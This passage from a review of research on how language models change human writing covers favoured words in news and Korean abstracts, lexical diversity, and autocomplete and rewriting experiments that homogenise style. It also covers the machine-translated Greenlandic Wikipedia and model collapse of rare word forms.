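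Juzek plots the change for French on a chart but gives no number. It lies somewhere between the Czech rise and, presumably, the Korean fall of 22.2%, a range too wide to be useful. Nobody seems to have published a comparable before-and-after count for French alone, so how far French news has changed remains unknown.

The absolute numbers are small even where the percentages are large. In English news, *emphasize* went from 17.9 to 25.7 uses per million words, which is one extra use in about 250 articles of 500 words each. GPT-4.1-mini used the word about 4,300 times per million tokens when finishing sentences, so text written that way could account for all the extra uses if it made up only 0.2% of the news. The same calculation for *additionally*, which rose from 15.2 to 22.6 per million, gives 2%. The figures differ tenfold, and the model probably uses both words less in ordinary drafting,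 so neither is a reliable estimate. But they suggest that a small share of machine-drafted articles could produce the whole rise while most journalists wrote as before.

The increases could also have causes other than language models. Theatres and stadiums were often closed during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, so words used in reviews and match reports, such as *captiver*, *poignant* and *palpable*, may have recovered when events resumed. *Géopolitique* could have risen because of the war in Ukraine. GPT-4.1-mini came out after the period under study, so it may have learned some of its preferences from the news of 2023 and 2024. Its close agreement with GPT-3.5, an older model, makes that unlikely for the list as a whole but doesn't rule it out for single words.

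Juzek partly addresses the pandemic problem with a longer series, which tracks words for emphasis, importance and care in ten languages from 2012 to 2024. Their average frequency was fairly stable until 2021, with some slow growth, and rose considerably after 2022. The French words were *importance*, *marquer* and *rigide* ("rigid"), though *rigide* does not seem to fit the theme of care. None of the three is among the ten words in the French table above.

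The mix of news sites is harder to account for. The collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of where each came from, and its sources change from year to year. If a crawler adds a batch of business sites, words like *innovant* will become more frequent even though no writer has changed style. The comparison words correct for this only if the new sources affect their frequency in the same way, and one extra batch can shift rare words much more than common ones.

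Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, objects that earlier English studies of this type measure one large body of text without any variation in how exposed its parts were to language models. The same objection applies to the news study. A stronger design would compare newspapers that adopted an assistant with similar ones that didn't, or sites before and after a ban. Juzek calls the findings correlational. The data also end in 2024, so they miss the period when assistants became much more capable and more widely used.

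### Korean news and Korean journals

Use of the favoured words fell by 33.2% in Persian, 29.9% in Japanese and 22.2% in Korean. Juzek's possible reasons include a changed mix of sources, slower uptake of assistants and overused words particular to each language. Software also has more trouble dividing Japanese into words and analysing Korean and Persian endings.

The quality of the lists could be part of the problem. A verb of emphasis appeared in 24 languages, but in none of these three. Of the ten languages without one, all but Icelandic and Serbian are Asian. Either the model favours different kinds of words in these languages, or the method is worse at finding the words it favours. In both cases, the average for 34 languages describes European news better than it does the rest.

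Lee's study of Korean journal abstracts found the verb *sisahada* ("suggest") at four times its expected rate in 2026. Lee argues that this doesn't contradict the news results. The abstracts showed no shift in 2023 and began to change only in the second half of 2024, so a news series that stops in 2024 would barely show the change. A word list drawn from news sentences also contains few of the verbs that scholars use to present findings. And Lee thinks that journalists rarely pass articles through a chatbot, while scholars often ask one to polish an abstract.

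The dates explain why Korean news didn't rise, but not why its favoured words fell by a fifth. A changed mix of sources still seems the most likely cause of that fall. The point about polishing conflicts with Lee's own experiments. When two OpenAI models polished real abstracts from 2019, the share containing *sisahada* rose only from 9% to 10% with one model and 11% with the other. The share was 27% when the newer model wrote abstracts of normal length from titles alone, and 23% when it rewrote a rough draft. The change in Korean journals therefore looks more like the result of drafting and heavy rewriting than of light correction.

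Lee also had English abstracts for most of the same articles, which can be used to test whether the new Korean is translated English. The English abstracts began to change in 2023, about a year before the Korean ones. But Korean marker words also spread among articles whose English abstract contained none of the fashionable English words, from about 24% before 2023 to 47% in 2026. A model may have written some of those English abstracts without using the listed words, so the true figure for articles whose English abstract no model had touched is lower, between 21% and 45% by Lee's estimates.

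Typical signs of translated Korean became rarer. The plural marker *deul*, which Korean often leaves out and translators tend to keep, appeared in 57.8% of abstracts in 2019 and 32.9% in 2026, so translationese doesn't explain the shift very well. Most of the words that became more common aren't equivalents of *delve* or *showcase*, and the only clear match with English is the verb for "emphasise".

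The rising words mostly belong to a formal layer of Korean vocabulary that comes from Chinese. Twelve such academic verbs together appeared 0.40 times per abstract in 2022 and 1.11 times in 2026. Ten plainer native expressions, including *araboda* ("look into"), fell from about 1.1 to 0.80. French has a comparable divide, and ChatGPT's preference for *également* over *aussi* in the presidential addresses shifts in the same direction. If models push each language towards its own formal register, they would make French stiffer rather than anglicise it. The news study can't show which is happening, because formal French and formal English share so many Latin words that *captiver* and *innovant*, for example, fit both explanations.

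The Korean data, unlike the news study, also track words that became less common. The share of abstracts containing *salpyeoboda* ("take a look at") fell from 21% to 9.9%. In 2019, abstracts with at least one of five rising words were as likely as others to contain it, but by 2026 they were much less likely to (7.3% against 12.7%). This suggests that writers or models switch whole abstracts into the new register, and it is good evidence that the favoured words are crowding out alternatives.

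*Gujojeok* ("structural") doesn't fit the pattern. It rose from 2.4% of abstracts in 2022 to 15.1% in 2026, the third-largest increase, but the five models Lee tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Korean company LG, never used it in more than 6% of the abstracts they wrote. Korean scholars may have adopted the word themselves, or they may use tools Lee didn't test. Either could also explain some of the smaller increases.

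### More favoured words, but no smaller vocabulary

If writers increasingly choose the same words, the vocabulary of published texts might shrink. In *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025) looked for this in English news from 20 countries. They compared 33,020 articles from 2018 with 29,047 from 2024, about 9.4 million words from each year after removing very common words such as "the".

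They used three measures of lexical diversity. The first is the 50-word average that Kendro and colleagues also used. The second, the Maas index, corrects the ratio of different words to all words for the length of the text, and a lower score means more variety. The third, MTLD, is the average number of words a text runs before its share of different words drops below 0.72. They also measured the share of words that appear on a list of words favoured by language models, which other researchers had compiled from biomedical abstracts. To see how much the scores vary by chance, they split each year's articles in half and compared the halves.

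| Measure | 2018 | 2024 | Change | Difference between halves of one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different words per 50-word stretch | 0.8801 | 0.8812 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Maas index | 0.01469 | 0.01482 | 0.00013 | 0.00016 |
| MTLD | 214.5 | 254.7 | 40.2 | 5.1 |
| Model-favoured words | 0.230% | 0.347% | 0.117 points | 0.016 points |

Model-favoured words became 50% more common, or roughly one extra in every three articles. But the first two measures of diversity didn't change by more than chance would explain, and MTLD rose, indicating more variety. Fitterer and colleagues therefore found no loss of lexical diversity. They suggest that assistants may encourage writers to replace repeated words, which would raise MTLD. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* describes the same rise in model-favoured words, such as *tapestry* and *testament*, across 490,000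 English-language web pages.

Longer articles may also explain the higher MTLD, although the measure was designed to be independent of length. The average article grew from 508 words to 574. Liu describes an earlier analysis in which answers on technical question-and-answer sites seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT, when they had only become longer.

As with the ChatGPT essays, these measures describe variety within a text, so they would miss a vocabulary that many articles share. Fitterer and colleagues suspect that such measures are unsuited to detecting a loss of variety across a very large collection. Korean abstracts show that variety within texts can rise while more texts use the same words. The number of different words per abstract held at 87 or 88 from 2018 to 2023 and reached 97.8 in 2026, while average length hardly changed. Over the same years, more and more abstracts used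 the same few verbs to present their findings.

### Words that fade

The favoured words seem to change as the models do. *Giyeohada* ("contribute") appeared in 11.9% of Korean abstracts in 2025 and 7.8% in 2026. Lee found that GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, used the verb in 77% of the abstracts it wrote, and LG's model from the same year used it in 72%. A 2026 OpenAI model used it in 6%. This evidence is only suggestive, because Lee tested just five models and a word chosen because it peaked in one year will tend to fall the next year anyway. If favoured words do change with the models, a list from one year will miss much of the next year's model writing, and a fall in an old favourite doesn't mean that people have stopped using assistants.

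The words have spread into English speech too. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found that *delve* was used about 44% more often than expected in unscripted science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, then less often than expected. In their experiment, 496 people kept using a chatbot's choice of synonyms after the chatbot was gone.

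The plainer Korean words have not recovered in the same way. Use of *araboda* kept falling through 2025 and 2026 while the fashionable verbs changed, so a French study would need to track plain words such as *aussi* and *il faut* as closely as *captiver*.

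## What happens to people's own writing: Indian and American essays

Word counts in published news can't show what a journalist would have written without an assistant. An experiment can get closer by randomly giving some writers an assistant and comparing their texts with those of the other writers. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) did this with 118 people from India and the United States in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. Everyone wrote in English, so the experiment tested cultural differences within one language and provides only indirect evidence about French.

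### Four short texts with autocomplete

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They kept only those who had lived their whole lives in one country. Each person wrote at least 50 words on a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, and a favourite festival or holiday, and then an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The first three topics bring out visible parts of a culture, and the researchers hoped the email would bring out less visible ones, such as how people address a superior.

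Some of the writers also got suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whenever they paused for a tenth of a second, it proposed up to ten words in grey, which they could accept with the Tab key or ignore by typing on. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's latest model when the researchers built the system, but it is now more than two years old. The writers couldn't give it instructions as they would in a chat. The researchers' prompt included the topic but no country.

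| | Indians, no suggestions | Indians, suggestions | Americans, no suggestions | Americans, suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 24 | 36 | 29 | 29 |
| Average time per text | 278 seconds | 180 seconds | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted | – | 25% | – | 19% |
| Share of the text that came from suggestions | – | 53% | – | 42% |

The Indian participants relied on the model more than the Americans did, perhaps because English wasn't the first language of most of them. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), which extends the experiment to whole emails, cites a second experiment with the same difference in acceptance.

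Suggestions saved the Indians 35% of their time and the Americans 30%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that Americans gained more, based on each writer's speed in words per second divided by the number of suggestions accepted. This measure counts the writer's own typing as a benefit of the suggestions. If two people both write 0.4 words per second, but one accepts two suggestions and the other accepts four, they score 0.2 and 0.1, even if the suggestions saved them the same amount of time.

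Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to edit the suggestions more often, in 63.5% of their texts compared with 59.4% for Americans. But they tested this gap on 100 random resamples of the data, a procedure that can make almost any gap look significant. With 144 Indian texts and 116 American ones, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the suggestions saved Indians less time or effort.

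### How much more alike the texts became

To compare the two countries, the researchers computed an embedding of each text and paired every Indian text with every American text on the same topic. With *n* Indian and *m* American writers, the similarity between the countries is

$$S=\frac{1}{4nm}\sum_{t=1}^{4}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos(x_{ti},\,y_{tj})$$

where *x* is the embedding of Indian writer *i*'s text on topic *t* and *y* that of American writer *j*'s. Without suggestions there were 2,784 pairs, with an average similarity of 0.48. With suggestions there were 4,176 pairs, with an average of 0.54. The difference is 0.44 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random pair written with suggestions would be more alike than a random pair written without them about 62% of the time, against 50% if the suggestions had no effect.

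The researchers' significance test treats these thousands of pairs as independent, although they come from 118 people and each text appears in dozens of pairs. The result is therefore less certain than the reported *p* < 0.001 suggests.

A second test supports this finding. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a text's embedding whether an Indian or an American had written it. It was right for 90.6% of the texts written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. On the emails alone, which mention no festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would have given 55% accuracy, so the suggestions removed nearly all the national difference that the classifier could find in the emails.

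The study's title says the writing moved "toward Western styles", and some of the evidence supports this. With the model's suggestions, Indians' writing shifted 0.22 standard deviations toward that of unassisted Americans, while Americans' writing shifted 0.12 toward that of unassisted Indians. Both shifts are small, though, and the Indians took more of their text from the model, which might be enough to explain the difference.

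The texts also became more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans. The most common suggestions for the email included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which aren't especially American. Much of the convergence may therefore be towards the model's own stock phrasing, which can make American writing less varied too.

Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence. An automatic checker found fewer errors in the texts written with suggestions, but the reduction was about the same for both countries and statistically significant only for the Americans. Without suggestions, Indians used fewer different words for the length of their texts than Americans did, and with suggestions the difference disappeared. The Indian texts became more lexically diverse by the usual measure, but also harder to tell from American ones.

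### Diwali, biryani and favourite celebrities

Agarwal and colleagues argue that AI suggestions replaced specific details with the kind of description an outsider might give. One Indian participant who wrote about the festival of Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who had suggestions, mentioned lights, sweets, new clothes and gifts, and called it a time of "happiness and warmth". A participant who wrote about biryani, a rice dish, without suggestions preferred the Malabar style with nutmeg, served with lemon pickle and date chutney. One who had suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices" and the way it melts in the mouth.

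They support the claim of lost detail with examples rather than counts, and some of their other examples don't fit it. The Diwali text written with suggestions also mentions oil lamps, fireworks and painting the house to welcome prosperity. In two texts about the harvest festival of Pongal, the writer without suggestions describes "drawing colours on the grounds", while the writer with suggestions names the patterns, *kolams*, and says that the festival honours the sun god. To show a general loss of detail, someone would have to count the named rituals, places and ingredients in all the texts, ideally without knowing which writers had suggestions.

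The model's first suggestions were strongly Western. For food it always began with pizza or sushi, and for festivals with Christmas. The first celebrity it suggested was almost always Western, and never the person the Indian participant ended up writing about. But people mostly ignored these first suggestions. Three of the 24 Indians without suggestions chose Christmas, as did five of the 36 with them, which is nearly the same proportion. None of the Indians without suggestions chose sushi, compared with three of those with them.

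Agarwal and colleagues report that the share of Indians who chose to write about an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44% when they had suggestions. The 44% seems to be a counting error. In the appendix's list of names, 13 of the 24 unassisted texts are about Indian figures (54%), as are 23 of the 36 texts written with suggestions (64%). Counting each of the 16 different Indian names in the second group only once gives 44%, but two of those names were chosen by more than one person. So there is little evidence that suggestions changed what people chose to write about, but better evidence that they changed the wording.

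A model from the writer's own country doesn't necessarily preserve their style better. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared GPT-4o's suggestions with those of Sarvam-M, a model by an Indian company, in a similar experiment with Indian participants. Texts written with Sarvam-M scored 0.575 for similarity to unassisted Indian writing, only slightly above the 0.559 for texts written with GPT-4o. Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian 92% of the time.

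### Asking a model to polish a finished text

Many people write a draft themselves and ask an assistant to improve it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) tested what this does to the differences between writers. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. The models followed neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar.

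The researchers scored the complexity of the writing in every text and calculated the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread. They report that rewriting cut the variance by 21% to 50%, which means the typical distance from the average fell by 11% to 29%. After rewriting, very plain and very elaborate writers were both closer to the middle.

The variance fell significantly, by between 18% and 50%, in ten of the main table's twelve combinations of model, instruction and source. It also fell when Gemini Pro rephrased the stories, but not significantly, and it rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the scientific abstracts. All three models are old by now, and no person chose which of their changes to keep.

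Sourati and colleagues also looked for the same narrowing in published writing, using about 780,000 Reddit stories, American local news articles and scientific abstracts from 2018 onwards. After ChatGPT's release, the variance of complexity declined in all three relative to its earlier trend. In the abstracts, it was already falling and began to fall faster.

They then used a detector to estimate the share of machine-written texts in each month and tested whether it predicted the later variance. It did for stories and abstracts but not for news, although only news had a sudden drop in variance when ChatGPT came out. The test on stories isn't very reliable because it used the previous 20 months to predict each month and had only 83 months of data. The rewriting experiment is the stronger part of the study.

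Polishing also makes a writer's traits harder to detect. The researchers trained classifiers on texts whose authors' age group, gender, politics or personality they knew, then applied them to rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by about six points on average but stayed above chance. The classifiers attributed texts to older, male or Democratic authors more often after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them. Some of this may reflect how the classifiers handle an unfamiliar style, since they had learned only from unedited writing. All the texts were in English.

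### Essays that don't take a side

Viewpoints can narrow as well as styles. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to use however they liked. Of these, 28 used it little, mostly for information or advice, and the other 27 had it write much of the essay.

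A second model then judged whether each essay argued yes, argued no, or stayed neutral. Heavy users' essays were neutral 68.9% more often than those of people without access. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else. Light users wrote much like the unassisted group.

However, the participants chose how heavily to use the model, so the comparison is no longer between random groups. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness might be inclined both to write a neutral essay and to let a model write most of it. A fair comparison would be between all 55 people with access and the 45 without it, but Abdulhai and colleagues report the results by level of use. Still, one would expect models to shift essays towards neutrality, since Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that they answer most survey questions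 near the middle of the scale.

A second part of the study avoids the problem of self-selection. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and revised after an expert commented on them. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

The students' changes were small and went in many directions, while the models' changes were larger and mostly moved the essays the same way, into an area of the embedding space where no student's essay was. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When Claude Haiku corrected the grammar, it removed "perhaps" and added the condition that the country isn't ready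 until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

This seems to contradict Sourati and colleagues, who say that rewriting kept the original meaning. They measured this by comparing the embeddings of each text and its rewritten version, and found a similarity above 0.95 in 87% of cases. But much of a score like this reflects the shared topic, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed for metaphors about time. A sentence that loses its "perhaps" would probably still score very high. So rewriting can keep the subject but change how firmly the writer takes a position.

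### The average over many experiments

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people doing creative work with and without generative AI. A shorter version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that AI made the work more similar by an average of 0.334 standard deviations, close to the 0.26 and 0.33 that Agarwal and colleagues found within India and the United States. The effect was strongest when people had to produce ideas for a specific problem, and weaker in very open tasks such as listing uses for an object.

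The 19 studies cover visual art and lists of ideas as well as writing, so the average isn't an estimate for essays or letters. Some of the studies tested people again after they had stopped using AI and found that their work was still more alike, according to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the news site PsyPost. De Rooij and Biskjaer call that evidence preliminary because it comes from a small group of studies. They also stress that one person's work can improve while the work of many people becomes more alike.

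### Traces of a first language in scientific English

French, Japanese and Korean researchers often carry some habits of their own language into their English, such as how they use articles or subordinate clauses. If assistants make everyone's English more alike, these traces should fade after 2022. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) tested this on abstracts from language technology conferences and found that most of the change came earlier.

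Researchers trained two open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, to guess an author's first language from an abstract. The choices were American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. The test used 50 abstracts per language from each of three periods.

| Abstracts published | Qwen3 accuracy | Gemma 3 accuracy | Qwen3 score for French | Gemma 3 score for French |
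|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 72.8% | 71.8% | 0.703 | 0.667 |
| 2016–2022 | 65.0% | 62.8% | 0.720 | 0.654 |
| 2023–2025 | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.690 | 0.723 |

The score for French is F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier fails to identify French authors or labels other authors as French.

Overall accuracy fell significantly between the first period and each of the later ones, but not between the second and the third. Google released its neural translation system in 2016, and Utami and Sasano think that such tools began smoothing out national habits years before ChatGPT. They can't show that the papers' writers used these tools. The subjects of the papers also changed over the same years, and a classifier may partly rely on subject, for example by linking work on Japanese text with Japanese authors. The labels are also estimates based on authors' names and the countries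 where they work.

French was an exception to the general decline. One classifier recognised it slightly less well over time and the other slightly better, but with 50 abstracts per period neither change means much. Utami and Sasano suggest, without direct evidence, that French researchers may have used tools less centred on English, or that French is close enough to English for traces of it to survive correction. The scores for Chinese also held steady, while those for Japanese fell from about 0.76 to 0.46 with Qwen3 and 0.51 with Gemma 3.

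French abstracts had stayed recognisable, but they became much harder to recognise when models rewrote them directly. Utami and Sasano had Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o revise the same abstracts, with instructions ranging from light proofreading to fully improving the fluency. After GPT-4o revised the abstracts from 2023–2025, Qwen3's score for French dropped by 0.480, the largest fall for any language in that period. The number of French abstracts it recognised fell from 30 of 50 to about six. These results are an upper limit on the effect in practice, because few researchers run their whole abstract through a model and accept every change. French authors may have kept traces of their language because they used such tools sparingly.

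Utami and Sasano suggest that the rewritten abstracts look more American, but judging by their figures for the most recent period, Qwen3 labelled roughly 170 of the 400 revised abstracts Korean and only about 100 American. The groups' grammar became more similar over time, but partly because Europeans began to use fewer articles, as East Asian authors had always done. Utami and Sasano see a move towards a neutral style that models prefer, rather than towards native English. That would fit the Cornell experiment, where writers from both countries got the same stock phrases in their emails.

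### No comparable experiment in French

Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment in which people write in a language other than English with and without a model's help. This is the main gap in the evidence on whether assistants change how people write in those languages. Abdulhai and colleagues name speakers of other languages as a key question for future research. The closest evidence is Lee's study of Korean abstracts, which shows a change in published writing but can't compare similar authors with and without an assistant.

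The English results might overstate the effect on native French speakers. Many of the Indian participants were writing in a second language, and earlier research that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that such writers get more use out of suggestions. People writing in their first language may have firmer habits and accept fewer suggestions. But models are trained on much less French than English, so their French suggestions might be less varied.

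The direction of the change could also differ in other languages. In English, GPT-4o first suggested pizza and Christmas, but models often use the language of a text as a clue to the country, as Wang and Suresh found with Chinese questions about law. Asked in French for a favourite holiday, a model might well suggest *le 14 juillet*, the French national day. A writer in Lyon would lose little by accepting that, but a writer in Quebec or Senegal would be more like the Indian participants, who also share a language with a country that supplies more of the training text.

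The Cornell design would need few changes to study this case. Researchers could have people in Quebec and France write in French on the same four topics, then count regional words such as *casse-tête*, as well as named dishes and customs, instead of relying mainly on embeddings. Another Quebec group could get suggestions in Quebec French, which would help separate the effect of suggestions in general from the effect of suggestions in the French of France.

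## Small-language Wikipedias and models trained on model-written text

In a language with very little text online, a few people pasting in machine translations can produce a large part of what later models learn from, whereas someone in Quebec who accepts a model's suggestions adds one text to an enormous number of French pages. The best-documented example is the Greenlandic Wikipedia, which a volunteer committee decided in September 2025 to close.

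### The Greenlandic edition

Volunteers write a separate edition of Wikipedia for each language, but hardly any of the roughly 60,000 Greenlandic speakers contributed to theirs. In Eurac Research's *Greenland*, minority-rights researcher Mattia Zeba recounts a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, which found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had produced much of the edition with machine translation. Their articles contained grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd factual claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the edition, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic only to people who couldn't read it.

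Wehr, the only active administrator, eventually asked for the edition to be closed. The request went to the Language Committee, a group of linguists and experienced volunteers that also approves new editions. On 12 September 2025 a member announced that the committee had accepted the proposal, in a comment reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. The member wrote that most articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors had first used experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later tools such as Google Translate, which often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. Wehr, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to find and delete this text. The committee wanted any remaining articles moved to the Incubator, a site where volunteers build editions that aren't yet ready.

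Machine-written text was one part of the problem. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and the committee noted a seemingly negative attitude to the project in Greenland. So the translations mostly filled a gap and didn't displace Greenlandic writers. One possible reason for the gap, based on Zeba's account of the country's institutions, is that Danish dominates the administration and becomes the main language of teaching in upper secondary school. Many of the people best placed to write an encyclopaedia therefore did much of their studying in Danish.

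No published count shows how many of the articles were bad, so the evidence is the judgement of the few people who could read them. Swahili has a count, but it covers how articles were made, not how good they are. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), which compared how Wikipedia editions present the same subjects, checked the history of 889 articles. It flagged articles created with Wikipedia's translation tool or by an account whose name ends in "bot", and articles where such accounts made up more than half of the recent editors. It flagged 44 of the 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 15% in Hindi, 13% in Vietnamese and at most 7% in most European editions.

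The 41.5% may include good translations that a Swahili speaker has corrected. The flagged articles also don't seem to have made the editions much more alike. When the researchers removed them, their measure of how differently the editions present religion fell only from 0.034 to 0.032. That average covers all the languages, though, and most of them had few flagged articles, so the effect in Swahili could be larger.

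Independently written Wikipedia editions contain things that translations from English would leave out. Taylor (2026), in *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, examined 5.4 million research publications cited in Wikipedia articles and found that the English edition doesn't mention 2.3 million of them. An edition made of translated English articles would presumably cite the same sources as the originals, so a model trained on it would get those sources a second time.

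### Why French is less exposed

As a hypothetical example, suppose enthusiasts publish three million words of bad machine translation in a language that has ten million words online in total. Those words make up 30% of the online text a model can learn from. In a language with a hundred billion words online, which is closer to the situation of French, they would make up only 0.003%.

Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* estimates that mainstream devices, operating systems and applications don't support over 6,000 of the world's more than 7,000 living languages. People who can't easily type their language can't produce much text in it, so Wikipedia may supply a large part of the text that exists. Developers often train models on Wikipedia because of its reputation for quality. *WETBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text on the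 site, warns that undetected model text there may make future models worse.

Bad text is also harder to remove from a small language. A developer can easily hire people to check French samples, but the Greenlandic pages looked plausible to everyone who didn't know Greenlandic, a group that probably includes nearly everyone who builds language models.

Poor training text can lead to nonsensical output, as in Inuktitut, a relative of Greenlandic spoken in northern Canada. Ali Mehdi of Heritage Lab, a northern Quebec company that builds tools for Indigenous languages, says in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026) that ChatGPT answers Inuktitut questions with "gibberish in Inuktitut". He blames OpenAI for taking Inuit data without consulting the communities. Scarce text could produce gibberish even with their consent, but if consulted,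 they might have pointed out which texts were worth learning from.

Broken text would score as varied on similarity measures, as gibberish in Basque did. If more competent models do give more uniform answers, a small language could have broken text now and uniform text once models learn it properly.

### How rare forms disappear

Zeba calls the Greenlandic problem a "doom loop". A model writes poor Greenlandic, someone publishes it, a developer collects it for training, and the next model writes worse Greenlandic. The same loop can occur in French without any mistakes, because a model can write correct sentences and still use some forms too rarely. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the gradual loss of quality and diversity in models trained on model output.

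*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) applies this to the variety within each language. In any language, a few words and constructions are very common and most are rare. Statisticians call the rare ones the tail. Vanmassenhove argues that next-word predictors favour what is already frequent, so repeated training shrinks the tail. The French example comes from machine translation experiments that Vanmassenhove and colleagues published in 2021. Their systems translated the English "president" far too often as the masculine *président* and too seldom as the feminine *présidente*. When they trained systems repeatedly on translated text, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared.

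Human learners simplify languages too. Children hear a small and messy sample, and over generations this pushes a language towards regular patterns. Vanmassenhove argues that such patterns let people say more, since someone who knows the rule for plurals can produce one they have never heard. People also drop words, as when "X-ray" replaced "Roentgenogram", but they keep adding them, and by one estimate English gains about 8,500 words a year. Spell-checkers and the printing press also favoured some forms over others, but Vanmassenhove considers a technology that writes the text itself to be new.

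The speed of the loss depends on how much human text remains in the mix. Let *h* be the share of a rare form in what people write, *m* the proportion of training text that models wrote, and *c* the fraction of the form's frequency that a model reproduces. If *s*ₖ is the form's share in the training text of generation *k*, then

$$s_{k+1}=(1-m)\,h+m\,c\,s_k$$

Suppose that people use *présidentes* in 4% of the places where some form of *président* occurs, and that each model uses it half as often as its training text does. If models wrote all the new text, the share would halve with each generation of models, from 4% to 2%, 1%, 0.5% and on towards zero. If people wrote half of the new text, the share would stop falling at 2.7%, and if they wrote a tenth, at 0.7%. In general, it settles at (1 − *m*)*h* / (1 − *mc*), where *m* is the fraction of new text that models write, *h* is the share in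 human writing, and *c* is the fraction of the training text's share that each model reproduces. The usual reply to fears of model collapse is that developers can limit the loss in this way by continuing to add human text.

The floor protects French a good deal and Greenlandic very little, because it depends on people continuing to write in the language. It also holds only if they keep their own habits. If French writers start using a form less because their AI assistants do, both *h* and the floor fall.

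The argument about tails also has a gap, because the formula predicts a loss only when *c* is below 1, and for some rare words, such as *captiver* in GPT-4.1-mini's French, it is far above 1. Vanmassenhove cites the jump in *delve* in medical abstracts as a sign of movement towards likely phrasing, but *delve* was an uncommon word that models made common. Assistants seem to replace one set of rare words with another, smaller set. The 2021 systems were also much weaker than current assistants, which have no difficulty forming *présidentes*. Vanmassenhove links part of the effect to beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence and which chat assistants generally don't use. The example shows that the loop can delete a form, but nobody has measured how fast it is doing so in French today.

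### Authors and models as distributions

Rare forms can also become rarer because people adapt to the language model. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyses this with a mathematical model of many authors who all use assistants. A style in this model is a probability distribution over features such as words and constructions. For example, an author who chooses *aussi* over *également* nine times out of ten has the style (0.9, 0.1) on that pair.

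Each author *i* has a current style *p*ᵢ and a preferred style *r*ᵢ, which never changes. The assistant has a style *q*. In each round, the author moves part of the way towards a mixture of their own preference and the assistant's style:

$$p_i^{t+1}=(1-\alpha_i)\,p_i^{t}+\alpha_i\big[(1-\lambda_i)\,r_i+\lambda_i\,q^{t}\big]$$

Here α is how fast the author changes, and λ is conformity, the weight the author gives to the assistant. λ ranges from 0, where the author ignores the assistant, to 1, where the author copies it completely.

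Thejaswi and colleagues compare three arrangements:

- Everyone uses the same model, and it never changes.
- Everyone uses the same model, and its developer keeps retraining it on what the authors write.
- Each author has a personal model. Its developer retrains it partly on that author's writing, with weight ρ, and partly on everyone's.

In the retrained versions, the new model keeps a share β of its old style and takes the rest from the new text. As long as β is below 1, it affects how quickly the styles settle but not where they end up.

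The diversity of the population is the average, over all pairs of authors, of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares each of two styles with their midpoint *x*:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{x_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{x_k},\qquad x=\frac{p+q}{2}$$

It is zero when the styles are identical and grows as they move apart.

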